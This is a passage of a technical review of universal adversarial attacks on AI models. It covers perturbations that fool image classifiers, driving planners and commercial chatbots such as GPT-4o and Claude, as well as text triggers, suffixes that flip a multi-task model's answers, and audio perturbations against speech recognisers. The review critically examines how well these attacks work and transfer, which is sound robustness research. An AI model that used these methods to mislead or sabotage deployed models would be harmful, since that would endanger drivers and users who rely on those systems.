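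Perturbations transferred less well from a different type of network. The researchers also used four vision transformers as surrogates. These models divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of relying on convolutional filters. Perturbations computed on them fooled the five convolutional networks on an average of 39.5% to 54.6% of images, depending on the surrogate. DM-UAP had the highest average for all four surrogates, leading AT-UAP by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points. None of the victim networks in these experiments was a transformer.

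With DM-UAP, GoogLeNet was the best of the five convolutional surrogates, although it had been the worst of six in 2016. Its perturbation fooled the other four networks on an average of 69.1% of images. DM-UAP's perturbation for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 50.0% of images, slightly above SGA's 48.3% in the 2025 experiments but well below the 63.4% reported in 2016. The gains over other methods are therefore meaningful within the 2025 experiments, where all methods attacked the same trained networks, but comparisons with earlier papers are unreliable. DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes to compute a perturbation for VGG-16, compared with 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA, but this is a minor drawback because the attacker has to compute it only once.

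### Weak transfer between driving models

Bouzidi and colleagues found much less transfer among their four planners. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and chooses the highest-scoring one. DiffusionDrive uses one design, while GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense are variants of another. The researchers computed a universal perturbation on each planner and added it to every frame from one camera. They measured the result with a driving score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, progress and comfort.

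In a separate white-box test, the perturbations lowered the driving scores of the planners they were computed on by between 28% and 76%. On GTRS-DP, a single perturbation for all frames did slightly more damage than perturbations computed for each frame. Evidently, a perturbation that worked on many inputs did not necessarily work on other models.

Bouzidi and colleagues then tested all 12 combinations of one planner as the surrogate and another as the victim. They describe transfer as near zero in the six that paired DiffusionDrive with a GTRS planner, but give figures only for the GTRS planners. The perturbation computed on GTRS-DP cut that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but lowered GTRS-Dense's only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GTRS-Aug's from 0.84 to 0.80. The perturbation computed on GTRS-Dense cut that planner's score to 0.57 and lowered GTRS-DP's from 0.87 to 0.81.

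Their attack success rate obscures how small these effects are, because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. The fall from 0.84 to 0.80 therefore appears as a 100% success rate. They call the transfer within the family "statistically meaningful", but they seem to have tested only 79 scenes, since all the collision rates are multiples of 1/79. If so, GTRS-Dense's perturbation raised GTRS-DP's collisions from four to nine.

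Three differences between the families could explain the failure:

- **Image network.** DiffusionDrive processes images with ResNet-34, while the GTRS planners use a network called VoVNet-99.
- **Resolution.** DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera image to 256 by 1,024 pixels and the GTRS planners to 512 by 2,048, so fine detail in v may survive in one but not the other.
- **Path selection.** DiffusionDrive refines its candidate paths in two steps, while the GTRS variants use a longer refinement process or score thousands of fixed paths.

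All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the differences occur together. An attacker could test the effect of resolution by rescaling v or by running one planner at both sizes. The GTRS results suggest that sharing an image network and resolution helps but isn't enough for strong transfer. GTRS-Aug shares both with the other GTRS planners, yet their perturbations hardly affected it. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to its training on altered images. The claim about architecture families also rests on only one planner outside the GTRS family.

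Another of their explanations conflicts with their set-up. They suggest that GTRS-DP's perturbation transferred slightly better because GTRS-DP refines paths in 100 steps, which would spread the damage over more features. But to save memory, they used only five steps when they computed attacks on GTRS-DP. They recommend several surrogates, random resizing and feature-level attacks to improve transfer, though they report no tests of these on the planners.

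Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, also report weak transfer, even between two closely related models. UniAda, first published in a journal in 2024, computes one perturbation for all frames of a driving video to make a model steer and accelerate wrongly. On the driving model CILRS, it caused an average steering error of 29.2 degrees in seven simulated videos. The researchers then added the same perturbations to the inputs of the related model, CILR. UniAda usually caused larger steering errors there than two rival attacks, but the researchers describe the transfer of all three as weak.

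Zhang, Keung and colleagues attribute this to the attack's dependence on the model's internal structure. That can only be part of the explanation, because CILRS is CILR with an extra component that predicts speed, and both learned from the same ten hours of driving. The perturbation budget of 2 brightness levels, a fifth of the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, may matter more. Each perturbation also came from a single video of 18 to 66 similar frames, so v could easily fit quirks of both the scene and the surrogate. A test with a larger budget and more varied videos could show whether either factor was responsible.

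### Transfer under common test conditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under shared conditions. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16, unless a method required something else. The table below gives error rates for per-input attacks. Its last two columns average the published results over three other convolutional networks and over four vision transformers.

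| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other type of network. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient more closely, and much of its gain is specific to that model. Momentum carries over part of each earlier step, which reduces some of this specificity. In the 2016 table, too, success on the surrogate predicted transfer poorly.

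All four attacks fooled transformers less often than convolutional networks, as one would expect if transfer depends on similarity between models. But VMI-FGSM still caused errors on almost half of the images given to the transformers, so the difference in architecture may not be the only reason for the near-zero result for driving planners. The planners' differences in resolution and output, or the smaller budget of 8, may also have contributed.

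The review also found that some published methods do not beat older baselines under the same conditions. Across the 13 tested models, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 38.3%, while the later attacks AI-FGTM, VA-I-FGSM and I-FGS²M averaged 36.3%, 32.3% and 31.4%. Wang, Ge and colleagues take such cases as a sign that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

A technique that helps per-input attacks may not help universal ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added momentum to two universal attacks that used 500 images, with AlexNet and VGG-16 as surrogates. Momentum raised the mean fooling ratio on four unseen networks from 28.1% to 41.9% for the attack using plain batch gradients. It lowered the ratio from 55.4% to 53.2% for SGA, probably because SGA already smooths the gradient by combining many small batches.

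## Can one perturbation steer commercial and multimodal models?

In most of the transfer tests between image classifiers, the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same photographs. An attacker targeting an image search engine or a chatbot that accepts pictures has no such surrogate, because the company publishes neither the model nor its training data. A chatbot also answers in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Recent attacks therefore compute v on a public, general-purpose model and rely on commercial models sharing its weaknesses.

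### A surrogate for any list of labels

The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. From a huge number of captioned pictures, the networks learned to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings and to keep mismatched pairs apart. If img(x) is the embedding of an image x and txt(y) that of a phrase y, CLIP can classify x by finding the label with the highest

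cos( img(x), txt(y) )

If "a photo of a hen" scores 0.30 and "a photo of a monkey" scores 0.22, the label is "hen". An attacker who knows the victim's labels can type them in to get a rough copy of the victim that provides gradients and requires none of the victim's training data.

CLIP or a close relative is also the image encoder in many multimodal models, which process images and text together, so the attacker has white-box access to part of those models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of an earlier attack on embeddings that misled the image generator BindDiffusion and the chatbot PandaGPT, which both use CLIP, but failed on DALL·E 3 and GPT-4. When the victim's encoder is unknown, the attacker has to assume that models trained on similarly broad data learn similar features.

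### Averaging over unseen images and unknown models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, state the goal as a double average. In the notation used so far, the attacker looks for the v that minimises

E[ loss(f(x + v), t) ], for x drawn from μ and f drawn from F, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here F is the family of models the victim might belong to, and t is the output the attacker wants. The loss measures how far the victim's response is from t.

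The attacker cannot compute either average, so they use a few available photographs in place of μ and one or more public encoders in place of F. The attack generalises only as far as those samples are representative. An average over models can also hide large differences, since a perturbation that always works on half of the models and never on the others has the same average success rate as one that works half the time on all of them.

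### Words in place of the victim's labels

UnivIntruder, the attack by Xu and colleagues, uses a single CLIP model as the surrogate. The attacker knows the victim's task, image resolution and complete list of labels, and has a public collection of images. The attacker doesn't have the victim's parameters or training data, and never queries the victim while computing v. The attacker's goal is to make the victim assign one chosen label to as many images as possible.

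At each step, the program takes a public photograph x with its own label y, adds v and applies a random transformation T. It then computes how far the embedding has moved, and compares that movement with the difference between two phrases:

- Image direction: d = img(T(x + v)) − img(x)
- Text direction for each victim label yᵢ: dᵢ = txt(yᵢ) − txt(y)

The attack treats cos(d, dᵢ) as the score of label yᵢ, converts the scores to probabilities and changes v to make the target label more probable. If the photograph shows a boat and the target is "hen", the perturbation should move the image's embedding in the direction from the text embedding of "boat" to that of "hen".

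The subtraction is meant to offset bias in the public images. Suppose they all have a slight blue tint. An attack on the raw embeddings would use part of v to compensate for the tint, and that part would be wasted on victims' images that lack it. The tint affects both img(T(x + v)) and img(x), so most of it cancels in the difference if it shifts both embeddings by about the same amount.

Including the other labels rewards v only for making "hen" more likely than the alternatives, rather than for raising an image's similarity to many things at once. The transformations are small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, plus mirror images and three randomly placed black rectangles. The rectangles keep v from depending on one small area.

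Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes. The figures are targeted success rates on ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 32 (on the 0–255 scale), averaged over four types of network:

| Version | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 73.0% |
| Raw embeddings instead of directions | 57.8% |
| Target label only, without the other labels | 18.8% |
| No random transformations | 5.2% |

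Directions contribute least here, although they matter more when the public collection is small. On CIFAR-10 they made almost no difference.

The attack doesn't need the exact wording of the victim model's labels. When Xu and colleagues replaced labels with paraphrases, such as "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", the success rate fell by less than five percentage points. A classifier of 83 celebrities' faces was harder to attack, because CLIP only weakly associates people's names with their appearance. The success rate rose above 90% when the researchers used four photographs of each person instead of the name. But in that test the program also warped the perturbation to fit the features of each face, so the pattern was not strictly fixed.

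### What the highest rates include

The abstract of the paper mentions success rates of up to 85% on ImageNet, 84% on image search engines and 80% on vision-language models. These are maxima from different settings:

| Victims | ε | Highest rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 ImageNet classifiers | 32 | 85.1% (MobileNet V2) | 67.1% |
| Seven types of ImageNet classifier | 16 | 49.4% (MobileNet) | 30.4% |
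| Four image search services | 16 | 84% (Baidu) | 71% |
| Three vision-language models | 16 | 80% (Claude 3.5) | 66% |

The 85.1% rate requires a budget more than three times the usual 10, and the ten volunteers in the paper's study could mostly see perturbations of that size. The rate also depends on the target. With "hen" as the target, the average over the seven types was 69.7% at a budget of 32. Three other targets had similar rates, but "Labrador retriever" reached only 23.0%. All the tests on commercial services used "hen".

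Several rival attacks had higher rates than UnivIntruder on individual types of network when they used a surrogate trained on ImageNet itself. At a budget of 16, the best of them averaged 28.5%, close to UnivIntruder's 30.4%, but it fell to 3.8% with CLIP as its surrogate. UnivIntruder's main advantage on ImageNet is therefore that it needs less access. However, its public images for that test came from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues removed the shared classes, but the remaining photographs are similar.

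For the commercial services, they uploaded 100 perturbed photographs and sorted the results by hand into categories. The 84% for Baidu counts search results for hens, for other birds, and for objects that merely looked like a hen, such as a plate with a hen-like pattern. If only hens and their breeds count, each of the four services was fooled on more than 40% of the images. The vision-language models had to say concisely what was in the picture:

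| Answer | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the real content | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the hen described as an overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real content | 16% | 20% | 18% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two rows as successes. Whether the second row should count depends on the attacker's aim. An answer that mentions a hen and a monkey might be enough for someone who wants to attract hen-related searches, but not for someone who wants to hide the monkey. In the fourth row, the answer reveals the tampering, so the attack is not stealthy even if nobody looks at the image.

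Four rival attacks scored under the same lenient rules reached only 6% to 23% on image search and 1% to 11% on the vision-language models, so lenient scoring doesn't explain most of the result. The sample size is a bigger concern. All fifteen percentages in the table are even numbers, which suggests that each model was tested on 50 photographs instead of 100. The margin of error on the 80% would then be about 11 points.

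Surprisingly, Claude 3.5 answered "hen" alone more often than ImageNet classifiers chose that label at the same budget. This may be partly because a classifier has to choose between "hen", "cock", "partridge" and other similar birds. "Hen" was among its five most likely labels for 68.0% of images. Commercial models may also have more in common with CLIP than a small ImageNet classifier does, but these experiments can't test that.

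A universal perturbation can also make a per-input attack faster. On an ImageNet classifier, Xu and colleagues used v as the starting point for an attack that uses only the victim's final labels. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Limiting queries per user would therefore be a weaker defence against an attacker who starts from v. Adversarial training helped more. Thirteen robust CIFAR-10 classifiers gave the target label to between 14.7% and 30.4% of perturbed images, compared with an average of 96.5% for ordinary classifiers.

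### Steering towards a picture

TarVRoM-Attack, by Lu and colleagues, uses a picture as the target. If the target is a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the victim model should describe every perturbed image roughly as it would describe that photograph. The attacker computes the perturbation v on several CLIP-like encoders, using 20 ordinary photographs per target.

Existing per-input attacks already do this for single images. At each step they take a random crop of the attacked image and a random crop of the target, and change v to make the features of the two crops more alike. In the universal version, the attacked photograph also varies from step to step, so the gradient depends on three random choices. One step might match a patch of grass to the cat's ear and the next a car window to the sofa, so each step may undo much of the previous step's progress.

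Small details cause a related problem. Vision transformers produce one list of features, called a token, for each patch of an image. A per-input attack can match each token to some part of the target because the photograph stays the same, but a universal attack that forces every token to match relies on coincidences that hold for only one photograph.

TarVRoM-Attack changes the procedure in four ways:

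- **Several target views.** Each photograph is compared with several crops of the target instead of one. The average of m independent crops has 1/m of the variance, so four crops halve the standard deviation.
- **An attention view.** One of the crops is always centred on the region to which the surrogate pays most attention, usually the main object.
- **Token routing.** Each token gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−(r − γ)/β)), where r is its highest cosine similarity to any part of the target. Tokens with r well above the threshold γ count almost fully and those well below it hardly count. The constant β sets how sharp the transition is.
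- **A learned starting point.** The program computes perturbations for many practice targets and repeatedly moves a shared starting point v₀ towards their average. Each new attack then starts from v₀ instead of zero.

The variance argument covers only the noise from cropping the target. The choice of photograph and how it is cropped still add noise, no matter how many target views the attacker uses.

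Lu and colleagues tested each perturbation on 30 photographs not used to compute it, with 100 targets in all. In the table, they add the components one by one. The baseline is their own universal version of a per-input attack.

| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal baseline | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| With several target views | 46.7% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| With an attention view | 51.0% | 48.0% | 11.7% |
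| With token routing | 52.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| With a learned starting point | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

The complete attack therefore gained 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. Most of the gain came from the target views and the starting point. When added to the other views, token routing gained one point on two models and lost 1.7 on the third, which could be chance. The starting point also saved time, since the attack did better on GPT-4o after 50 rounds with it (54.7%) than after 300 rounds without it (52.0%).

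Per-input perturbations were almost useless on new images. One of the strongest, FOA-Attack, succeeded on 93.0% of the images it had been computed for but on 3.3% of others. TarVRoM-Attack's rates on GPT-4o were 85.5% and 61.7%. That gap of 24 points is far larger than the two or so points in the 2016 experiments on ImageNet, where the attacker had 10,000 images. The number of photographs probably explains much of it:

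| Photographs used to compute v | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on those photographs | 95.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Success on new photographs | 9.0% | 27.0% | 42.3% | 61.7% |

Success on new photographs was still rising steeply at 20, so the published rates may understate what this method can do.

### A language model as the judge

Lu and colleagues had the victim model caption both the perturbed image and the target picture. GPTScore used a language model to rate how similar the two captions were in meaning. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success.

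That is a low bar. On GPT-4o, 61.7% of images passed, but the average score across all images was 0.27, so the images that passed averaged at most about 0.44, even if every failure had scored zero. A stricter check used three keywords for each target. On GPT-4o, 52.0% of captions contained at least one keyword, 34.5% at least two and 9.9% all three. The attack often brings the target's main object into the caption but rarely reproduces the whole scene.

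The judge does not seem to pass captions at random, since it passed only about 3% of them when FOA-Attack's perturbations were added to new images. The three strongest methods also rank in the same order by keywords and by GPTScore on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The absolute rates depend heavily on the threshold, so the 61.7% is not directly comparable with the 54% that Xu and colleagues report for UnivIntruder on the same model.

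In Lu and colleagues' tests, UnivIntruder scored 17.9% on GPT-4o. The tests put it at a disadvantage because it steers towards a phrase, while the judge compared the caption with the caption of a whole picture. The targets were also more varied than a single hen. But a method that works well only for some targets is less useful to an attacker than its best result suggests.

The version of the victim model also matters. UnivIntruder had an 80% success rate on Claude 3.5, the most vulnerable vision-language model in Xu and colleagues' tests, but 10.9% in the later tests on what appears to be Claude 4.5. Between the two papers, its success rate fell by a factor of three on GPT-4o and seven on Claude, so the change of Claude version may account for part of the larger drop.

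Newer models have replaced all of these, so a success rate on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 is evidence about the models of 2024 and 2025 rather than the services people use in October 2026. Lu and colleagues also test, in an appendix, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which also have successors. Researchers could keep the results current by rerunning published perturbations on each new model, which takes little effort.

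### When the attacker controls only some of the images

A chatbot that reads a web page may receive ten images at once, two of which are an attacker's advertisements. *LAMP* addresses this case by computing two fixed perturbations on Mantis-CLIP, an open model that accepts several images. The attack aims to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

Its objective has five terms. Three make the correct answer less likely and push the model's internal features and attention away from their normal values. The other two are specific to inputs with multiple images. A "contagious" term maximises the average attention from the tokens of unaltered images and text to the perturbed images, so that the disturbance spreads to the unaltered content. The last term weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt ("image 2"), so that the attack depends less on where the perturbed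 images appear.

With LAMP's perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 12, seven open models answered an average of 75.8% of questions wrongly across five benchmarks. The best earlier attack in each case averaged 56.3%. These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so the lead of 19.5 points is more informative than the 75.8%. The error rate under the weakest rival attack is also a rough upper limit on the rate without any attack. On Mantis-CLIP, that rival averaged about 44%, compared with 71.9% for LAMP, so LAMP's perturbations probably added at least 28 points to the error rate.

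Two results need independent confirmation. LAMP was more successful on several unseen models (e.g. 79.4% on Qwen-2.5) than on its own surrogate, the reverse of the usual pattern. The contribution of the contagious term is also unclear, because removing it lowered LAMP's score by about 3 points in one of the paper's comparisons and about 12 in another.

The paper also compares LAMP with X-Transfer, a 2025 attack by Huang, Erfani and colleagues that targets CLIP and, according to its title, aims for "super transferable" perturbations. Averaged over the five benchmarks, X-Transfer caused about 47% wrong answers on Mantis-CLIP, not much more than the weakest rival. This is poor evidence against X-Transfer in its own setting, because the benchmarks suit an attack designed for several images. UnivIntruder's score also fell sharply when a competitor tested it. Lu and colleagues note that X-Transfer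 can steer a model only towards ten fixed text descriptions, while their own attack accepts any picture as the target.

### One patch for several driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests visible patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. It targets Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three open models that take in views of the road and recommend an action in words. In one scenario, a pedestrian is on a crossing and the patch is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. The researchers optimised one patch for each model and a universal patch for all three, using only the models' answers.

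The rates below are shares of video frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action at the crossing:

| Patch | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Made for OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| Made for LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| Universal | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The transfer rates of 73% to 91% that the paper emphasises are ratios rather than success rates. Each is success on the victim divided by success on the model the patch was made for. One published ratio, 0.85, is too low, because 72.1% divided by 71.7% is about 1.0.

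The universal patch did slightly worse on every model than the patch made for LeapVAD alone, so optimising for three models at once brought no visible benefit. Because the patch was optimised on all three models it was tested on, its results don't show whether it would transfer to an unknown model. The single-model patches are better evidence of what an attacker could do without knowing which model a car runs. They succeeded in 58% to 72% of frames on the other two models.

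This is far more transfer than the near-zero effect between families of driving planners. But the perturbations for the planners could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, while a patch has no such limit. The paper attributes most of the transfer to similar image encoders and argues that Dolphins and LeapVAD form a pair because both rely on CLIP. The table gives little support for that pairing, since the patch made for LeapVAD worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. Each rate also comes from five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames, so differences of a few points mean little.

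The models phrase their answers differently, so the researchers used CLIP's text encoder to score them on a common scale. They had used the same kind of score to optimise the patches, making the model's answer similar to a sentence such as "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear." The optimisation could therefore have produced patches that elicit wording CLIP rates as close to that sentence, even where a person would read the advice differently. Human readers could check a sample of the answers. The comparison drives also had no patch, so the researchers would need a drive past an ordinary advertisement to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any large, bright picture beside the road.

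## What do the goals mean for text, speech and physical objects?

The formal definition assumes that the attacker can add a small v to x. This doesn't work for a sentence, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small numerical amount. In speech, the attacker can add v, but a loudspeaker and a room change v before it reaches the microphone. On a physical object, the attacker usually has to cover part of the scene. The required fooling rate 1 − δ still applies in all three cases, but the perturbation budget ε must be redefined or replaced.

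### A fixed phrase added to any text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, define a universal trigger as a fixed sequence of tokens that the attacker puts before or after any input. If v ⊕ x is the trigger followed by the text, an attacker who wants the label t looks for the v that minimises

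E[ loss(f(v ⊕ x), t) ], for x drawn from μ, with v at most K tokens long

For text, a limit K on trigger length replaces ε. Longer triggers work better but are less stealthy, and even a single word is visible to readers.

Words are discrete, so the attacker cannot adjust v in small steps. Wallace and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would most reduce the average loss, then swapped them in, one position at a time. On a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

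Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. The trigger contained a name, and an attack on a "who" question succeeded only if the model answered with exactly that name. A trigger computed on one model, the surrogate, succeeded on 48.3% of these questions against that model, but on only 4.2% to 21.9% against three others. When they used two separately trained copies of the surrogate, success fell to 34.4% against the original model but rose to between 7.3% and 33.5% against the other three. Adding a surrogate can involve the same trade-off in image attacks.

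### Does the text still mean the same thing?

A faint change to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but a few extra words can change what a text says, and the model may then be right to change its answer. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept words that express sentiment out of the triggers they added to film reviews.

Wallace and colleagues had no such rule in another test, where models decided whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. But a person might also read the altered sentence as a contradiction. Adding "tv" instead lowered another model's accuracy on such pairs to 1.45%, which is better evidence of a model error because "tv" doesn't negate anything. Both words were strongly associated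 with contradictions in the training data. The models had apparently learned to treat them as evidence of a contradiction regardless of the rest of the sentence, which resembles the feature explanation for image UAPs.

The attack becomes much easier when triggers are allowed to change a text's meaning. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made triggers more grammatical by allowing only common sequences of word types and penalising phrases that are improbable under the language model GPT-2. Accuracy fell from 91% to as low as 4% on positive film reviews, and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. However, one trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and many people would also call a review that opens this way negative.

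They also reran the 2019 search with openly negative words allowed, and accuracy on positive reviews fell to 8.6%, compared with 29.1% when Wallace and colleagues excluded those words. The two classifiers may have differed, so the gap of about 20 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much less effective the attack becomes when it has to preserve the meaning.

### Triggers that sound natural

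A trigger can preserve the meaning of a text and still look like gibberish. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out that the words in the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" had an average frequency of 14 in a standard collection of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A simple check of word frequency could therefore flag the trigger.

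Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker adjusts the numbers instead of the words, and an ℓ2 limit keeps the numbers close to their starting values. This is another norm budget, but it limits the generator's input to keep the phrase fluent. They also excluded sentiment words. In the table below, the accuracies are for eight-word triggers on film reviews, and the human ratings cover triggers of three, five and eight words.

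| | Unaltered text | 2019 method | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive reviews | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Accuracy on negative reviews | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Ratings of "natural" | 83.1% | 22.8% | 44.3% |
| Ratings of "unnatural" | 14.4% | 72.0% | 50.5% |

The fluent triggers reduced accuracy by 6 to 11 points less than the less fluent ones, but were considerably harder to spot. Even so, half of the ratings for the natural triggers were "unnatural", possibly because a fluent phrase can still be out of place. For example, the trigger "combined energy efficiency" lowered accuracy on negative reviews to about 20%, but it has nothing to do with films. When people compared triggers from the two methods, 77.8% of the judgements favoured the natural one when the triggers were shown alone, and 61.2% when they were placed before real text.

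The natural triggers also transferred to some extent. Triggers computed on an older type of network lowered the accuracy of BERT, a more capable language model, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. On a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, the drops were 29 and 18 points.

Once a defender knows the trigger, a fixed phrase is easier to block than a fixed pixel pattern, because an ordinary text search finds every copy of the phrase. Unknown triggers are harder to detect. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) proposes detecting them with honeypots, which are decoys that attract attackers.

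### One suffix for many questions

An ordinary text classifier performs one task, so a trigger for it attacks only that task. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial model that can perform many tasks. A developer writes a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news text is about sports. Jev receives the question and the text separately and returns a probability for each option. The attacker can add a suffix to the text but cannot change the question.

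The suffixes had at most 32 tokens and could not contain words that name the subject of the question. For example, a suffix for the sports question could not mention sport or teams, so the correct answer stayed the same. These rules limit length and preserve meaning, but they don't require the suffix to be fluent.

For each of nine collections of documents, Liu and colleagues computed one suffix from ten documents and tested it on others. The suffixes changed a correct "yes" to "no" on 114 of 264 unseen documents, or 43%, while a neutral note like one a person might add changed none. The success rate ranged from 10% on two collections to 67% on patents. All 264 decisions had been correct and confident before the attack, so existing errors do not inflate the rate. The experiment doesn't show whether a suffix could also turn a correct "no" into "yes".

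Suffixes computed for individual documents succeeded on 32% of their targets. The universal suffixes did better, probably because Liu and colleagues gave the universal search a larger budget.

They then tested each suffix on the other eight collections, each of which had its own question. The model stays the same while both the data and the task change, so this is neither data generalisation in the usual sense nor cross-model transfer. The average success rate over the 72 combinations was 18%, but one suffix changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other collections. It had changed only 50% on its own collection, which consisted of full scientific papers. A possible reason is that a suffix has to be unusually strong to affect the answer after such a long text. The same suffix changed 45% of the answers about court decisions, which are also long.

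Standard injected commands, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. A developer who tested only those commands would have concluded that Jev was safe. The findings come from one model, and each transfer rate is based on 20 documents, so we don't know how far they apply to similar models. Other research has found fixed strings that weaken the safety training of language models across many requests. However, Liu and colleagues cite a later study of 13 open models in which transfer was poor and inconsistent.

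### Loudness, timing and echoes

A digital sound recording is a list of numbers, so the attacker can add v to x as with an image. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, had to redefine success instead, because a transcription can be slightly wrong and still be perfectly readable. They count the characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original transcription into the new one, and divide by the length of the original. Writing "test sentense" for "test sentence" gives an error rate of 1/13, or about 8%. An attack succeeds only if this character error rate (CER) exceeds 50%:

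P( CER(f(x), f(x + v)) > 0.5 ) ≥ 1 − δ, subject to ‖v‖∞ < ε

How noticeable v is depends partly on the loudness of the speech, so Neekhara and colleagues also report the relative loudness in decibels:

20 × log₁₀( ‖v‖∞ / ‖x‖∞ )

At −32 decibels, the highest peak of the perturbation v is about 2.5% of the highest peak of the speech. This has been compared to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

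That comparison may understate how loud v is. Speech reaches its peak only briefly, while an optimised perturbation can stay near its limit throughout, so the difference in average loudness is probably smaller. The perturbation is also easier to hear during pauses, when no speech masks it. Neekhara and colleagues published sound samples but did not report a listening test.

They computed v from 5,000 recordings with full access to DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, and tested it on recordings they had not used. They then tested the same perturbations on a recogniser based on a different network, WaveNet:

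| ε | Relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

Data generalisation was nearly perfect, since success at ε = 300 was 89.5% on the recordings used to compute v. Transfer between models was much weaker. The jump on WaveNet between the last two rows is partly an effect of the 50% threshold, because the average error rate rose only from 47% to 60% but this moved many recordings past it.

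These results assume that the attacker can edit the recording. The perturbation v lasts about nine seconds, and the program cuts off its end or adds silence there to match the length of the recording x, so the two always start together. An attacker who plays v through a loudspeaker doesn't know when the person will start talking. At 16,000 samples per second, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts v by 1,600 samples.

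The room also adds echoes. The microphone receives v along several paths, and each path k has its own delay dₖ and strength aₖ. At sample n, it therefore records

x(n) + Σₖ aₖ × v(n − dₖ)

An echo that travels one metre further than the direct sound arrives about 47 samples later. The attacker would have to average over many delays and echo patterns, as Xu and Singh did for distorted images. The attacker also no longer controls relative loudness, because it depends on how far the speaker and the loudspeaker are from the microphone. A bystander next to the loudspeaker may hear v clearly even if it is faint in the recording.

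Neekhara and colleagues' attack is untargeted. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a universal attack that is also targeted, on a model that recognises 109 speakers. The target is simpler than a chosen transcription because the model outputs one name from a fixed list.

### Patches that look harmless

A pattern that changes each pixel by a few brightness levels is hard to use on a physical object. Printing, lighting and the camera can all change the colours by more than that, and the attacker cannot alter the rest of the scene. The adversarial patch, which Tom Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore gave up imperceptibility. The attacker replaces a small area completely:

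x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × v

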